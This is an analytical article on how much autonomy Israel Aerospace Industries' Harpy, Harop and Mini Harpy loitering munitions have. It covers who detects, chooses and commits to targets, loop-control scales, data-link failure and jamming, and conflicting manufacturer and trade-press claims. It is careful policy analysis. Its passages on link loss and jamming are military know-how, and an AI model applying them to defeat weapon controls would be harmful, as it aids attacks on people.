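# Degrees of autonomy in Israeli loitering munitions: Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy

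## What does it mean for a loitering munition to be autonomous?

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, sells three related models. Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, detects air defence radars by their transmissions and attacks them with no operator after launch. Harop, first shown in public in 2009, carries a day-and-night camera, and IAI sells it as a weapon that attacks targets an operator picks on the video. Mini Harpy, a smaller and newer model, carries both a radar-detecting receiver and a camera, and IAI offers it with either mode of attack. People call both Harpy and Harop "autonomous", but they often mean quite different things by it.

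Loitering munitions were first developed for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying radars and missile sites or forcing them to shut down. A mobile radar is hard to hit if its crew switches it on only for short spells, because the attacker may know roughly where it is but not its exact position or when it will next transmit. A munition that can wait overhead for hours can be launched while the radar is off. Over Lebanon in 1982, Israel had great success combining decoy drones with missiles that home on radar signals. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces Harpy to that experience.

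Waiting also distinguishes a loitering munition from a missile. Both are single-use, and both can correct their course and home on a target. But an ordinary homing missile has very little time or space to search, so whoever fires it normally has a particular target in mind. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) points out that people who launch a loitering munition may know only the broad category of target it will hit, not when or where. Many models also let an operator call off the strike. Waiting times vary widely between models, with about ten minutes for the American Switchblade and nine hours for Harpy NG, a later version of Harpy.

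A reusable drone can also wait in the air, usually for longer than a loitering munition; the American Global Hawk stays up for more than thirty hours. An armed drone carries weapons and returns to base, while a loitering munition has its warhead inside its body and destroys itself in the attack. The distinction isn't strict, because some larger loitering munitions can return to base if they find nothing to hit.

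Between launch and impact, either a person or onboard software must choose which object the munition will strike. A person can choose by watching video sent over a radio link, while software can choose by comparing sensor readings with a stored description.

### Autonomous at what?

Boulanin and Verbruggen, who surveyed autonomy in weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that experts use the word "autonomy" in three ways. Some mean how far people take part in the task, and others mean how sophisticated the machine's processing is. A third approach is to identify which functions run without human input. Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer this approach because they consider it imprecise, and perhaps meaningless, to call a whole system autonomous.

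The functional approach suits loitering munitions well because flight, search, target choice and attack are easy to separate. In material quoted by Bode and Watts, IAI advertises Harop as having both "autonomous platform operation" and a human in the loop. These are compatible because the aircraft can fly itself to its holding area and circle there while a person looks for the target and orders the attack. Even the flight may involve little autonomy, since many military aircraft with "autonomous navigation" only follow a series of coordinates that an operator typed in.

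Other weapons automate different functions. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. On their account, a precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself but does not do its own targeting. A Samsung sentry gun picks out targets with motion detectors, but it cannot travel by itself and does not fire by itself. Such mixtures are common. Of the 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting that Boulanin and Verbruggen found for SIPRI, 50 used it only to aid a human operator who kept the decision to attack, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and 31 could not be classified from public sources.

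A weapon's sophistication is a separate question from its autonomy, because a simple rule can replace a person's choice of target as completely as a complex one. A landmine follows a very simple rule, exploding if the weight on it falls within a certain range, yet no person picks its victim. Target recognition software in existing weapons mostly checks whether a signature matches a stored template, so some engineers prefer to call it automation. That is a reasonable description of the engineering, but the debate about the three Israeli weapons is over the choice of target.

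### Nine decisions in an attack

A loitering munition may be in the air all day, and an attack with one involves at least nine decisions, so "Who decides?" is too general a question. A decision here means any point at which events could go one way or another, whether a person settles it by judgement or software settles it by rule.

1. Launch: whether to send the munition at all, and when.
2. Search area and time: where it may circle and look for targets, and for how long. The area is its loiter area.
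3. Permitted kinds of target: what sort of object it may attack, for example certain types of radar.
4. Detection: whether there is anything there, such as a radio pulse above the background noise or a warm shape in an infrared picture.
5. Identification: what the thing is. The pulse may come from a missile battery's radar or from something harmless, and the warm shape may be a launcher or a lorry.
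6. Choice of the individual target: which of the suitable objects to attack, this radar or the one on the next hill.
7. Commitment to attack: whether to begin the attack on it now.
8. Terminal guidance: how to steer the final dive onto the target already chosen.
9. Breaking off: whether to stop an attack that is under way. An operator may call it off, or the munition may break off by its own rule, for example because the radar has stopped transmitting.

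Boulanin and Verbruggen call loitering munitions the only offensive weapons known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously, but add that humans set the search area, loitering time and target category in advance. People also make the launch decision, even for the most independent of these weapons. Machines routinely handle terminal guidance, and few people object. Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy differ mainly in how they detect, identify and choose targets, commit to an attack and break it off.

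The limits people set beforehand on a munition's search area and time can be tight or very loose. They might send it over one known radar site for ten minutes or over a whole border region for nine hours, and the second leaves far more to chance. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, has argued that a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability and, with it, human control. That seems right, at least where the surroundings are the same, but nine hours over an empty sea may be more predictable than ten minutes over a town.

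Software cannot work from a phrase like "enemy air defences", so someone has to turn the permitted kinds of target into a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a profile as the conditions under which a system will apply force, and describes one as a technical necessity for any weapon that finds and strikes targets independently. A profile can only approximate the intended targets. If it specifies a band of radio frequencies, for example, any emitter (anything transmitting radio energy) in that band qualifies, even one beside a clinic. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted in 2017 that existing target recognition systems could not tell whether civilians were near the target.

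With no operator involved, several of the nine decisions also happen in one step. Once a signal fits the profile and no other signal matches it better, the munition identifies the object, selects it and starts the attack on the basis of that single comparison. A human operator makes these decisions separately, and can recognise a vehicle as a launcher, prefer another one, and then wait a minute because somebody is walking past.

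### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject uses a shorter scale, which the roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted from research on how people supervise automated machinery. Bode and Watts reproduce the five levels of human control from Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016) and add to each a label from the popular "loop" vocabulary. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) lists the levels again without such labels.

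| Level | What the person does | Label in Bode and Watts | Label by approval or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a specific target before starting any attack, often by looking at it | In the loop | In the loop |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the system generates | In the loop | In the loop |
| 3 | Approves an attack on a target that the system has identified | On the loop | In the loop |
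| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that the system has selected | On the loop | On the loop |
| 5 | Takes no direct part; the system selects the target from its profile and attacks | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

Definitions conflict at level 3, where a human approves a target the system has chosen. Bode and Watts call this "on the loop". Boulanin and Verbruggen call it "in the loop", following Human Rights Watch, which defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that delivers force only on a human command and an on-the-loop weapon as one that acts under a person who can override it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still cites the Human Rights Watch wording for weapons on and out of the loop. Manufacturers' usage also matches Human Rights Watch's, though perhaps for other reasons. Bode and Watts, whose table would put most loitering munitions on the loop, report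 that makers advertise them as "human-in-the-loop" because an operator authorises strikes against targets the system has designated.

The more useful distinction is between approval and veto, and the last column of the table uses it. Human in the loop, which IAI calls "man in the loop" or MITL, means that the weapon attacks only after a person approves that particular target. Human on the loop means that the weapon attacks unless a supervising person stops it. Human out of the loop means that the weapon selects and attacks a target with no person approving the attack or able to veto it. The distinction matters if the radio link fails or the operator looks away for ten seconds, because an attack that needs approval does not happen, whereas one that needs only the absence of a veto goes ahead.

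Bode and Watts still have a reason for wanting level 3 kept apart from the two above it, because an operator can approve an attack with little thought or information. A United States delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the system recommends exercises little, if any, judgement. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, warns that "in the loop" could mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming the weapon for its mission. (Programming alone does not meet the definition above, since nobody has approved a particular target.) In Sharkey's example of a mistake that a hurried look invites, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.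 An operator who sees only the narrow picture on the screen can approve the wrong target in good faith, so having a person "in the loop" does not show how much that person knew.

"Out of the loop" describes only part of the attack. According to Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons whom Bode and Watts quote on Harpy, the person who launches the weapon decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and Harpy selects the particular radar. Even at this level, level 5, people still make three decisions.

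A weapon's degree of autonomy can also depend on the mode its operator selects. The South Korean firm DODAAM built its Super aEgis II sentry gun to run without supervision, then offered three modes after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. In the first, the operator must enter a password and give the order to fire. In the second, the operator can override the gun, and in the third, nobody supervises it. DODAAM said that all its users had chosen the first. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose a similarly flexible legal rule, under which the level of control required for each use of a weapon would depend on the mission, the place and the task. To judge how autonomous a munition with more than one mode was in a particular attack, outsiders need a way to find out which mode the crew selected.

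### Fire-and-forget

A weapon is fire-and-forget if it needs no operator input after launch, whether or not it chooses its own target.

Two missiles that need no human control after launch can differ in how much they leave people to decide. In one case, a crew spots a tank, identifies it as an enemy tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires. The crew has chosen the target and committed to the attack, so the missile handles only terminal guidance, following that tank and hitting it. In the other case, the crew launches a missile towards an area, programmed to strike any radar it finds transmitting there. The crew decides on the launch, the area and the kind of target, and the missile does everything from detection onwards. If there are two radars in the area, the crew cannot know beforehand which one the missile will hit.

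Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute part of the confusion over "autonomous" to how missile engineers use the word. Engineers may call a weapon autonomous when it can find a target that someone has already assigned to it, even if it cannot choose between targets. Some fire-and-forget missiles can also select their own targets. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone can be given a search area instead of a specific target, and it then looks for armoured vehicles there with no human approval after launch, although an operator can guide it with a laser instead. In its search mode it works much like a loitering munition, but without the long wait for a target.

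## What does Harop's operator decide, and what does the munition do itself?

According to most of IAI's publications, Harop's operator picks the target on a video screen and orders the attack, while the munition flies itself to the area, tracks the chosen target and steers the dive. IAI's October 2025 brochure is harder to interpret because it describes the munition as if it also found and identified the targets. Some analysts report that Harop can attack radars with no human involvement after launch, but the evidence for that is weak.

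### How IAI put a person into the attack

No one could control the original Harpy after launch. Around 2000, IAI (then Israel Aircraft Industries) was developing a version with a data link. The aviation magazine Flight International reported that the link would let ground forces assign targets to the munition in flight. IAI planned to send a "squadron" of Harpys to one area, where they would circle, receive continuous updates on possible targets and attack in the order of priority sent by a ground station or an aircraft. Each would carry a camera as well as a radio receiver.

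An operator can allocate targets over a link without looking at them. A person who assigns a munition to one emitter rather than another chooses the individual target, but the receiver would still detect the emitter, and the person may know it only as an entry on a list.

Reports conflict on how far IAI developed this version. In an undated item about a $100 million sale to China, Flight International wrote that the latest Harpy already had the link. The Israeli defence journalist Arie Egozi, reporting Turkey's purchase of 108 Harpys, also wrote that IAI was known to have integrated it. But in January 2005 Flight International still described the improved Harpy as a future weapon. The United States was then demanding that Israel cancel an upgrade of China's existing Harpys, and Egozi reported that the upgrade would have added the link.

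IAI was also looking for foreign partners. According to Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone*, it discussed a weapon called Cutlass with the American firm Raytheon in 1999. Cutlass combined Harpy's airframe with Raytheon's sensors. Its direct radio link reached up to 150 kilometres, and relays built into each weapon could extend that range. In 2005 a team that included IAI offered Harop to Britain under the name White Hawk, but the defence ministry insisted on an all-British team.

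Harop appeared in public shortly before the 2009 Aero India show. In an early report, Flight International said it had an electro-optical sensor, which let an operator select targets while it circled, and a satellite data link that worked throughout its six hours in the air. IAI now advertises nine hours and calls the sensor an EO/IR seeker, meaning an electro-optical and infrared camera that finds and tracks targets by day and night.

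One of IAI's two reasons for the change was that Harpy cannot find targets that do not transmit, including switched-off radars, tanks, command posts and most missile launchers. A camera can find all of these and follow them if they move. Defense Update also lists missile silos and shelters, which Harop could strike as their crews opened them to fire.

The other reason was collateral damage. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* quotes a company source who called the "big difference" from Harpy the replacement of its radiation seeker with a camera and "the insertion of a human operator in the attack loop". The source said this greatly helped to avoid collateral damage. The two reasons are connected. A radar's signal gives a good deal of information about the type of radar, but an infrared picture can be ambiguous, so a weapon that finds targets by camera needs either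 a person or very good software to interpret the picture.

Buyers may also have wanted an operator. *Loitering Munitions* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017) reports that the US Air Force abandoned its own loitering munition, LOCAAS, in the early 2000s because it judged the lack of human oversight too risky. This is evidence of one large customer's view at the time, but it doesn't establish IAI's reasons.

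### A mission from launch to impact

A Harop unit has launchers, munitions and a mission control shelter, from which the crew controls the munitions. IAI (2017) says that the shelter provides "man in the loop" operation and lets the crew engage a target or abort an attack in real time. A data link carries video from each munition to the shelter and commands from the shelter to the munition. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) puts the link's range at about 200 kilometres. Airforce Technology gives Harop a flight range of 1,000 kilometres, so the link may limit Harop's attack range more than fuel does, at least without a relay or a satellite connection.

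IAI's website used to describe a whole mission. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes part of that description, and an article in The Aviationist, written with IAI's help, gives nearly the same sequence. The accounts agree because both come from the manufacturer, so neither confirms the other.

Before launch, the crew programs the munition with a "holding area", IAI's name for the loiter area. The munition leaves its canister, flies there by itself and circles, while an operator in the shelter checks its position and status from time to time. Several Harops may be circling at once. The operator selects one to search with, directs it to the target area, and continues to check on the others.

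The operator then searches through the munition's camera, selects a target on the video image and starts the attack. The munition tracks the target and dives on it, at any angle from nearly flat to vertical, and the warhead explodes on impact. The operator can send a second Harop to film the damage. If the operator calls off the attack, the munition can go back to circling and attack something else later. *HAROP loiters with intent* (Donald, 2009) already reported this when IAI brought the weapon to that year's airshow.

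On this account, people make eight of the nine decisions in an attack. They decide on the launch, the search area and the permitted kinds of target. The operator detects and identifies the target on video, chooses it, commits to the attack and can break it off. The munition handles only terminal guidance. Harop doesn't need a target profile, because the operator can work from an order such as "launchers only, and none near houses". This is level 1 on Sharkey's scale.

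After the operator approves an object in the picture, the software has to track it automatically as the picture changes. If a lorry passes behind a building or overtakes a similar lorry, a tracker can lose it or switch to the other vehicle. The Aviationist gives Harop a circular error probable of less than a metre, which means that half of all shots should land within a metre of the aiming point. That figure measures how accurately the munition hits what it is tracking, not how often the tracker stays on the right object, so somebody still has to watch the screen during the dive.

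Other functions may also be automatic. According to Vayu Aerospace's article, the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, and Harop "conducts its own automatic processes during this time". The article doesn't list these processes, which could range from holding the camera steady to marking possible targets for the operator.

IAI's smaller Green Dragon, also called Mini Harop, divides the work between operator and munition in the same way. The operator uses a tablet-sized panel to designate the target on video at up to 50 kilometres. Its warhead weighs 3 kilograms, compared with Harop's 15. In Germany, IAI and the arms firm Rheinmetall paired Harop with a reconnaissance drone, the KZO, in a system called WABEP. Such a pairing could let the drone find the target before the munition arrives. Watts and Bode report that the partners had completed tests by the end of 2011, but that the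 German military decided not to buy the system.

### What the 2025 brochure promises

In one sentence of its October brochure, *HAROP* (2025), IAI describes the munition as doing almost everything itself. It uses its camera to seek targets in a designated area for up to nine hours "without prior intelligence". It will also "locate and identify them, plan an attack route", and then pursue the strike. In the next paragraph, IAI describes Harop as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control" and adds that it "may be aborted if required". IAI also lists "Man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage" among Harop's highlights.

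These phrases imply different levels of control. A person who only supervises the weapon and may abort its attack is on the loop, which is Sharkey's level 4. A "man-in-the-loop attack" should need a person's approval, which means at least as much human control as level 3. "Supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control" combines "supervised", which implies a veto, with "human-in-the-loop", which implies approval.

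The table sets the brochure beside IAI's older account of a mission.

| Decision | Older account | October 2025 brochure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | People | Not stated |
| 2. Search area and time | People, before launch; the operator can redirect the munition | A "designated area", presumably set by people |
| 3. Permitted kinds of target | People, through the operator's orders | Not stated |
| 4. Detection | Operator, on video | Munition |
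| 5. Identification | Operator, on video | Munition |
| 6. Choice of the individual target | Operator | Not stated |
| 7. Commitment to attack | Operator | Operator, if "man-in-the-loop attack" means approval |
| 8. Terminal guidance | Munition | Munition |
| 9. Breaking off | Operator | Operator, by implication |

All the phrases would be true if the munition's software found objects, identified them and worked out a route, then presented a target to the operator, who would approve or refuse it and could still abort during the dive. That would be level 3. It would also be a real change from the older account, because the operator would judge the software's suggestion instead of searching the picture.

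Loose writing is a simpler explanation. When IAI announced a naval version in 2017, it also wrote that Harop "searches, detects, attacks and hits" targets, then described man-in-the-loop control from the shelter in the next sentence. The company seems to use the weapon's name for the munition and its crew together. However, the 2017 text does not mention identification or route planning, and IAI may have added software for them since. Route planning is the more plausible addition, since working out a path to a known point is ordinary guidance work. Identifying a vehicle from a picture is much harder, and the word "identify" in a brochure is weak evidence that the munition can do it alone.

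IAI's promise of a human in the loop for Harop at least seems deliberate. *Harpy NG* (2025), an IAI brochure from the same month, calls Harpy "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system", a description IAI does not apply to Harop.

IAI's product page for Harop repeats the sentence about seeking, locating and identifying targets almost word for word, but doesn't mention an operator, supervision or the ability to abort. Watts and Bode quoted an older description from IAI's Harop page, which they last checked in January 2023, saying that the operator "uses the video image to select a target". IAI has evidently rewritten the page since. The omission is poor evidence that the weapon has changed, because the brochure still describes a man-in-the-loop attack. But the older text was IAI's clearest statement of who chooses the target.

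### Can Harop also home on radars by itself?

Several publications say Harop can also find a radar by its signal and dive on it, as Harpy does. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who make the claim most carefully, wrote in 2017 that Harop has both a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous one, which seems to be reserved for SEAD missions. Antebi (2018), in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Israeli research institute INSS, describes Harop as able to locate and attack targets "with no human intervention, for example, by homing in on radar signals". If these publications are right, Harop can attack radars, the targets Harpy was built to destroy, without an operator.

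The claim that Harop can home on radar looks weaker when one checks the references. Antebi cites the Center for the Study of the Drone, whose entry for Harop lists its size, endurance and warhead but not radar homing. The same overview lists countries that have bought "Harpy/Harop" as if it were one product, which may be why Harpy's seeker was attributed to Harop. Watts and Bode quote Antebi's sentence in their catalogue as the view of "analysts", although they list only cameras as Harop's sensors. Boulanin and Verbruggen rely on trade press and reference websites for the two modes, and cite no document from IAI.

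Trade-press claims that Harop kept Harpy's radio seeker go back at least to 2009. Defense Update's report of the unveiling says that Harop "augments" the seeker with a camera, which implies that it has both. In July of that year, Perry (2009) described two guidance modes, one using radio emissions and the other using an operator with a camera. Much of his description matches Defense Update's, and he gives Harop the 150-kilometre link with relays in each weapon that Defense Update had attributed to Cutlass, so he was probably not reporting independently. Airforce Technology also describes two modes, but it places the electro-optical sensor inside the radio seeker, which makes no technical sense. Its article on IAI's flight demonstrations repeats the claim of an "anti-radar homing system" a few lines after describing man-in-the-loop control. None of these accounts includes a test, a photograph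 of the receiver or a named official who says that it exists.

IAI's own descriptions suggest instead that Harop has no anti-radiation seeker, the passive radio receiver that detects a radar's transmissions and steers Harpy towards their source. Its 2017 announcement calls Harpy an autonomous anti-radiation munition and Harop a camera-guided, man-in-the-loop one. The October 2025 brochure lists only an EO/IR seeker. The company source in Vayu Aerospace's article spoke of replacing Harpy's seeker, not adding to it, and The Aviationist also reports that Harop swapped the radar sensor for a camera.

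The publicity for Mini Harpy also suggests that Harop has no anti-radiation seeker. IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025) calls that weapon "the only loitering munition with a dual EO/IR and anti-radiation (AR) seeker". This is doubtful as a claim about the world market, since Watts and Bode list both kinds of sensor for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but IAI is unlikely to have overlooked a second seeker on Harop, its own best-known product. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* likewise says the smaller weapon combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with man-in-the-loop camera guidance, which would hardly be a new combination if Harop already had both.

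As the manufacturer, IAI has an interest in stressing human control, so its assurances about operators deserve some suspicion. Its list of Harop's seekers deserves less, because a radar receiver would be a selling point and IAI has no clear reason to hide one. It openly advertises autonomous attacks on radars for Harpy and Mini Harpy.

The camera-only account is therefore better supported, at least for the standard Harop that IAI sells today. The rival account may have begun with the two-sensor weapon that IAI was planning in the early 2000s. Flight International described it as a new aircraft with a "dual electromagnetic/electro-optical sensor and advanced datalink", which sounds much like a Harop with a radar receiver. IAI might have dropped the receiver before selling the weapon, or a customer might have ordered a version that kept it. A Harop without a radar receiver cannot home on radars,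 but its software might still be able to use the camera to attack without approval.

### If the link fails

Harop's operator sees and acts only through the radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. IAI's 2025 brochure says Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". GNSS is satellite positioning, such as GPS, so this immunity helps the aircraft keep track of its position but does not protect the data link to its crew. The brochure, IAI's 2017 announcement and The Aviationist's account do not say what Harop does when the link fails.

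If the link fails before the operator has approved a target, the munition should not attack. It might instead circle until the link returns, fly to a safer place or crash where it will do no harm. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the operator of a loitering munition may order it to self-destruct or resume circling, but those orders would need a working link, so the munition needs a rule written in advance for when the link fails. A rule that told it to carry on and pick a target would make "man in the loop" false whenever an enemy jammed the link, but nothing in IAI's material suggests such a rule.

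If the link fails after the operator has approved the attack, the munition can still finish the dive without help. If it does, it becomes a fire-and-forget weapon and the operator can no longer abort the attack. If it breaks off instead, an enemy could defeat repeated attacks with a jammer beside the target. An army that wants the target destroyed has reason to prefer that the munition continue, but an operator who has just seen a bus pull up next to the target would want it to break off. The link may also fail in only one direction, leaving the operator able to send an abort command but unable to see whether it is needed.

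The link can fail without jamming because the earth is round. Radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so an aircraft loses contact with a ground antenna when it drops below the horizon. A standard approximation puts the lowest usable height at the distance squared divided by 17,000, with both in kilometres and the antenna near ground level. That is about 150 metres at 50 kilometres, and about 2,350 metres at Harop's advertised range of 200 kilometres. A Harop descending on a target at full range would therefore lose direct contact while still more than two kilometres above it. A higher antenna would reduce these heights, and hills would increase them.

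IAI's source told Vayu Aerospace that the munition can abort seconds before striking. At long range, the operator's order to abort would have to pass through something overhead, such as a satellite or another aircraft. Flight International's early report mentioned a satellite link, which would work, and relays like those planned for Cutlass might also work, if Harop has them. The problem is worse at sea because, as The Aviationist notes, there are no relays to pass on a ship's signal and the ship keeps moving. IAI adjusted the Maritime Harop's communication channel for this reason, but its announcement does not explain how.

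## Which targets can Mini Harpy attack without a human?

Mini Harpy can attack a transmitting radar without a person's approval, according to the most detailed account of its autonomous mode. It is unclear whether it can also attack a target that isn't transmitting, such as a parked missile launcher or a tank, by itself. IAI advertises "Fully Autonomous operation as an option" but doesn't say which targets the option covers.

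### Targets that "blink"

IAI (2019) announced Mini Harpy just before the February Aero India show, as a tactical weapon for field and naval units. It has a quiet electric motor and weighs less than half as much as Harpy. Crews launch it from a canister on a vehicle or ship, and IAI also mentioned helicopters. The Aviationist describes it as a larger version of Green Dragon, IAI's small camera-guided munition, with an added anti-radiation seeker. This is the kind of radio receiver Harpy uses to home in on radars.

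Boaz Levy, who then ran IAI's missile and space business, said the problem was "fast moving targets that 'blink' for a few seconds at a time". This could describe radars that transmit briefly or vehicles that leave cover briefly, and he didn't say which he meant. A weapon aimed at known coordinates is of little use against either. Levy said Mini Harpy waits in the air until the target appears and then destroys it "within seconds".

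That is very little time, even for a munition already in the air. IAI gives a speed of 200 knots, or about 100 metres a second, so Mini Harpy would take almost 50 seconds to reach a target five kilometres away. If a radar transmits for ten seconds, Mini Harpy must be within about a kilometre when the transmission starts to hit it before it goes silent. Once the radar is silent, the receiver has no signal to follow. According to The Aviationist, Harpy breaks off its attack when this happens. But the radar is still there, and its crew may need several minutes to pack up and drive away.

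An operator also needs time to notice the target, look at it and approve the attack, which is an argument for letting the munition attack by itself. The argument is strongest when the target goes out of sight, such as a launcher backing into a tunnel. It is much weaker for a radar that has only stopped transmitting, because a camera can keep it in view while the operator decides.

### What the second seeker adds

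A radio receiver can detect a radar many kilometres away in any direction, but it gives no picture of the place. From one position it gives only the radar's direction, so the munition has to take several bearings along its flight path and locate the radar where they cross. A one-degree error in a bearing amounts to about 175 metres at a distance of ten kilometres. A camera can show what is there, but only in the small patch of ground it is pointing at, so searching a whole valley with it could take a long time.

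Using one sensor to direct another is called cueing. If Mini Harpy's receiver detects a radar and the camera turns towards it, the operator has a small area to search instead of the whole loiter area. The operator may then see what the signal could not reveal, such as that the source is a decoy transmitter on a trailer, that a real radar is parked beside a school, or that nearby launchers are more valuable targets than the radar.

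Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025) gives the closest public description of how Mini Harpy switches from its radar seeker to its camera. The munition homes on a radar while it transmits. If the radar shuts down, the operator can use the camera to find and attack it or other silent targets, such as launchers, support vehicles and command posts. A crew that switches off its radar to escape Harpy would therefore not be safe from Mini Harpy. IAI's announcement, brochure and product page don't explain whether the receiver aims the camera automatically or the operator has to aim it.

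Bad weather limits the value of combining the seekers. Wylie (2023), in *IAI to Deliver Long Range Loitering Munitions*, reports that together they allow Mini Harpy to detect and attack targets in severe weather. This is plausible for radar targets, because radar signals pass through cloud that blocks a camera. But an operator who can see only cloud cannot check what the receiver has found. The crew would have to bring the munition below the cloud, give up the attack, or let it attack on the radio signal alone.

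### Three ways to attack

Mini Harpy's equipment allows at least three modes of attack. In each, people decide on the launch, the search area and the permitted kinds of target, and the munition steers its own final dive. According to The Aviationist, Mini Harpy flies to the loiter area the same way Harop does.

When homing on radar, Mini Harpy can attack without human approval. It circles while its receiver listens for signals, and its software compares each one with the target profile. When a signal matches, the munition selects that emitter and dives on it. The one apparent difference from Harpy is that Mini Harpy's operator can still call off the attack, according to The Aviationist. If so, an operator who is watching over a working link is on the loop, at level 4 of Sharkey's scale. If there is no working link or nobody is watching, the attack is out of the loop.

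**Cued attack.** As in radar homing, the receiver detects a radar and the software matches it to a type. The camera then turns towards the source, and the operator examines the video and approves or refuses the strike. After approval, the munition tracks the object and dives. This mode is level 3, with a human in the loop. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a report for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, similarly describes Mini Harpy as detecting emitters while a person with a video feed approves the strike.

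In camera search (level 1), the operator takes control and uses the video to find and attack a target, as with Harop. This mode does not use the receiver.

| Decision | Radar homing | Cued attack | Camera search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Detection | Munition, by radio | Munition, by radio | Operator, on video |
| 5. Identification | Munition, from the signal | Munition from the signal, then operator on video | Operator, on video |
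| 6. Choice of the individual target | Munition | Operator, starting from what the munition has found | Operator |
| 7. Commitment to attack | Munition | Operator | Operator |
| 9. Breaking off | Operator, if the link works; perhaps also the munition, if the signal stops | Operator | Operator |

The Aviationist describes only radar homing and camera search. Kayser supports the existence of a cued mode, in which one seeker directs the other, as does Army Recognition's account of the handover. The equipment also suggests such a mode, because it would be odd to put both seekers on one aircraft and never use them together.

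It is also unclear who selects the mode, or when. "As an option" could mean a setting the crew can change during a mission, or a feature a government can choose when it buys the weapon. If it is a purchase option, some countries' Mini Harpys might have no autonomous mode.

### Does the autonomous option cover silent targets?

The Aviationist reported in January 2022 that Mini Harpy can select targets "fully autonomously" when it uses its anti-radiation seeker against emitters, but needs man-in-the-loop guidance when it uses its camera against anything else. Watts and Bode's catalogue quotes The Aviationist for the same division, so it adds no separate evidence. A month earlier, Kayser had found it "unclear what the fully autonomous mode would entail". He thought the weapon would most likely detect and attack a target without human approval, but did not say which kinds of target.

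On its product page, IAI offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option" for Mini Harpy, which it says can strike both emitting and non-emitting targets. It does not assign different modes to the two types of target. In its September 2025 brochure, IAI drops the words "fully autonomous" but makes what may be a broader claim, that Mini Harpy can carry out "automatic search and engagement" against "stationary and moving targets of all types". It also lists "Man in the Loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage.

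The ambiguity does not arise with Harpy. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) uses "fully autonomous" to describe a weapon that searches for enemy radars and can find them only with a radio receiver. Harpy's hardware therefore limits which targets it can choose. Mini Harpy carries a camera, so its software and operating rules would have to limit its choice of targets.

There are at least three ways to read IAI's claims, and they require very different technology.

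On The Aviationist's narrow reading, Mini Harpy can attack only emitters without approval. For this, IAI would need a receiver, a library of radar signals and a rule that prevents the munition from starting a camera-guided attack by itself. It has sold the receiver and the library in Harpy for decades. "Targets of all types" would then be careless wording, or would mean that the weapon can attack all types of target, some with an operator's help. Even "moving" could apply to emitters, since a warship can use its radar while it sails.

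On a middle reading, "automatic search and engagement" describes what the munition does before and after a human decision. The software might sweep the camera over an area and mark possible vehicles on the screen, then track and dive on whichever one the operator approves. The software would have to detect and follow objects in a picture, but the operator could reject its mistakes before the attack. This reading would also reconcile the brochure's two phrases, as a similar reading does for Harop's brochure.

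On the broad reading, Mini Harpy can find a silent target with its camera and attack it without approval. It would then need automatic target recognition (ATR) good enough to act on. ATR is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes. IAI would have to build a target profile from images, set the confidence level required for an attack, and write a rule for choosing among several vehicles. Distinguishing enemies from friends would also be harder than with radars, because two armies may drive the same model of lorry, while a radar's signal can indicate a particular air defence system.

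In one case between the narrow and broad readings, Mini Harpy would start an attack on a transmitting radar, the radar would go silent, and the camera would guide the rest of the dive without an operator. The munition would then hit a silent target that it had selected by its signal. If the camera had already locked on to the radar, this would require little more than a good tracker. If it hadn't, the software would have to work out which of several vehicles had been transmitting, and a bearing with an error of 175 metres might not be precise enough for that. Such a mode would deal well with Levy's problem of blinking targets, but IAI has not said that it exists.

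The public evidence does not show which of these readings is correct. Watts and Bode describe an IAI promotional video in which Mini Harpy flies reconnaissance and strike missions against radars and ground vehicles. Such a video can show what the munition hits, but not whether a person approved the strike. Wylie reports that Mini Harpy has an anti-tank warhead, which suggests that IAI expects customers to use it against armoured vehicles. Most of those would have to be found by camera, but the type of warhead does not indicate whether a person selects them.

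The Jerusalem Post reports that Mini Harpy has been tested in combat since 2019, but it names no source and gives no place, target or mode of attack. Even if the claim is true, it does not show what the munition can do without an operator.

IAI's statements from 2019 give the narrow reading some support. In its announcement, IAI did not call Mini Harpy autonomous, and it said the camera provided "high quality video footage for the operator". IAI also promised operators control up to the last moment, but people could stop an attack under all three readings.

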